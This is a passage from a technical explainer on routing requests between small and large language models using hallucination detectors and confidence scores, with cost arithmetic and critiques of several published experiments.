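In the selection example, a detector with 78% sensitivity and 90% specificity could choose which of the small model's requests to send to the large model. Of 1,000 answers by the small model, 80 contain a hallucination. The detector catches 62 of these and misses 18, and it also flags 92 clean answers. The large model then answers the 154 flagged requests again. If it hallucinates on 3% of them, it adds about 5 errors, for a total of 22 or 23. The combined hallucination rate is about 2.2%, compared with 3% for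 the large model alone, and the cost is about $3.85 per 1,000 requests instead of $12.

This result is probably too optimistic, because flagged requests tend to be harder than average. If the large model hallucinates on 10% of them, the overall hallucination rate is 3.3%. That is slightly worse than always using the large model, but this approach still costs less than a third as much.

An experiment by Niu and colleagues gives some support for using a detector this way. They had two models answer each of 450 RAGTruth test inputs and used their own detector to choose between the answers. When the models were Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, choosing the answer with fewer flagged spans reduced the hallucination rate by 21.6% compared with a random choice. These two models hallucinate in about 53% of their RAGTruth answers on average, so a cut of that size would still leave a rate of roughly 42%.

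Requiring an answer with no flagged spans reduced the rate by 63.2%. But the detector presumably flagged both answers for some inputs, leaving nothing to select. Part of the larger reduction may therefore come from leaving out difficult inputs. A real service would have to either pay to generate more answers, as Niu and colleagues suggest, or decline to reply. They also found the smaller models' errors with a detector trained on the same kinds of answers and labels, which is an easier task than most operators face. Selection also reduced hallucinations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

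This experiment tested choosing between individual answers. No published experiment appears to show that a running reputation built from detector flags lowered a service's error rate.

Several other proposals go beyond the evidence. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combine several uncertainty scores into one detector and suggest using it to choose the most trustworthy answer from several models. Their main experiments test how well the detector identifies hallucinations, not how well it chooses between models' answers.

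TruthLens has a premium mode in which several models check and correct each other, with an estimated 70-85% fewer hallucinations at three to five times the cost. The proposal doesn't test this, and its own formula for majority voting suggests a smaller benefit. With M models that each have an error rate ε, and a correlation of ρ between their errors, it gives

combined error rate = ε × (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

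As M grows, this approaches ρε. The proposal puts ρ at 0.4 to 0.6 for models from different families, so voting alone could remove at most 40-60% of errors, however many models vote. Debate between the models might remove more, but that would need to be tested.

Switching models can also conflict with the router's rules for longer conversations. According to vLLM, Themis can lock a session to one model while that model is using tools, because the result of a look-up should usually go back to the model that requested it. HaluGate checks answers at this same point, so an operator who wants to retry flagged answers on another model should test whether the lock allows it. A model's reputation should affect the choice before the first tool call, when switching is still easy.

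### Routing by confidence before the answer

Another approach is to estimate how likely a model is to fail on a particular request, before it writes anything. Nandakishor M (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement*, combines three signals from inside the model into a confidence score. One measures how well the model's representation of the question matches that of a separate reference model, another how much the hidden states settle down in the later layers, and the last comes from a small trained network. The score then selects one of four routes:

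| Confidence | Route |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | The local model answers |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | The system retrieves documents first |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | A larger model answers |
| Below 0.35 | A person reviews the request |

The method reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the baseline, at 1.6 times the baseline's cost. SelfCheckGPT, which generates several answers and compares them, scored 0.76 at 4.2 times the baseline's cost. Always retrieving documents scored 0.80 at 2.8 times the cost, so most of the improvement over the baseline may come from retrieval alone. The confidence score helps mainly by making retrieval less frequent.

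These results are weak evidence about current models. Nandakishor M tested the method only on a model with 360 million parameters and trained the confidence estimator on 72 examples. The training set also labeled examples by type of question, with factual and technical questions as high-confidence and personal questions as low-confidence. The estimator could learn to recognize these types without learning when the model is wrong. It gives "explain machine learning" a score above 0.80, although a model that small could easily explain it incorrectly.

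A larger test shows how hard it is to predict failure. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different signals predict whether a small model will answer correctly. On familiar kinds of question, simple confidence signals, such as the spread of the model's output probabilities, had an average AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57, where guessing gets 0.50. The paper's probe, which combines hidden states from all layers, reached 0.69 on familiar kinds of question and 0.65 on unfamiliar ones.

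Wu and colleagues measure routing skill separately because a system can be fairly accurate even when its router is poor. If a small model gets 60% of questions right and a large one 80%, sending a random half of the questions to each gives 70% with no routing skill. Likewise, a router should lower the hallucination rate more than a random split with the same cost does.

Probes and internal signals don't work for most commercial models, but unlike HaluGate's flags, they don't need a grounding context. A system could therefore use them to decide when to search for documents on factual questions that HaluGate can only label as unverified.
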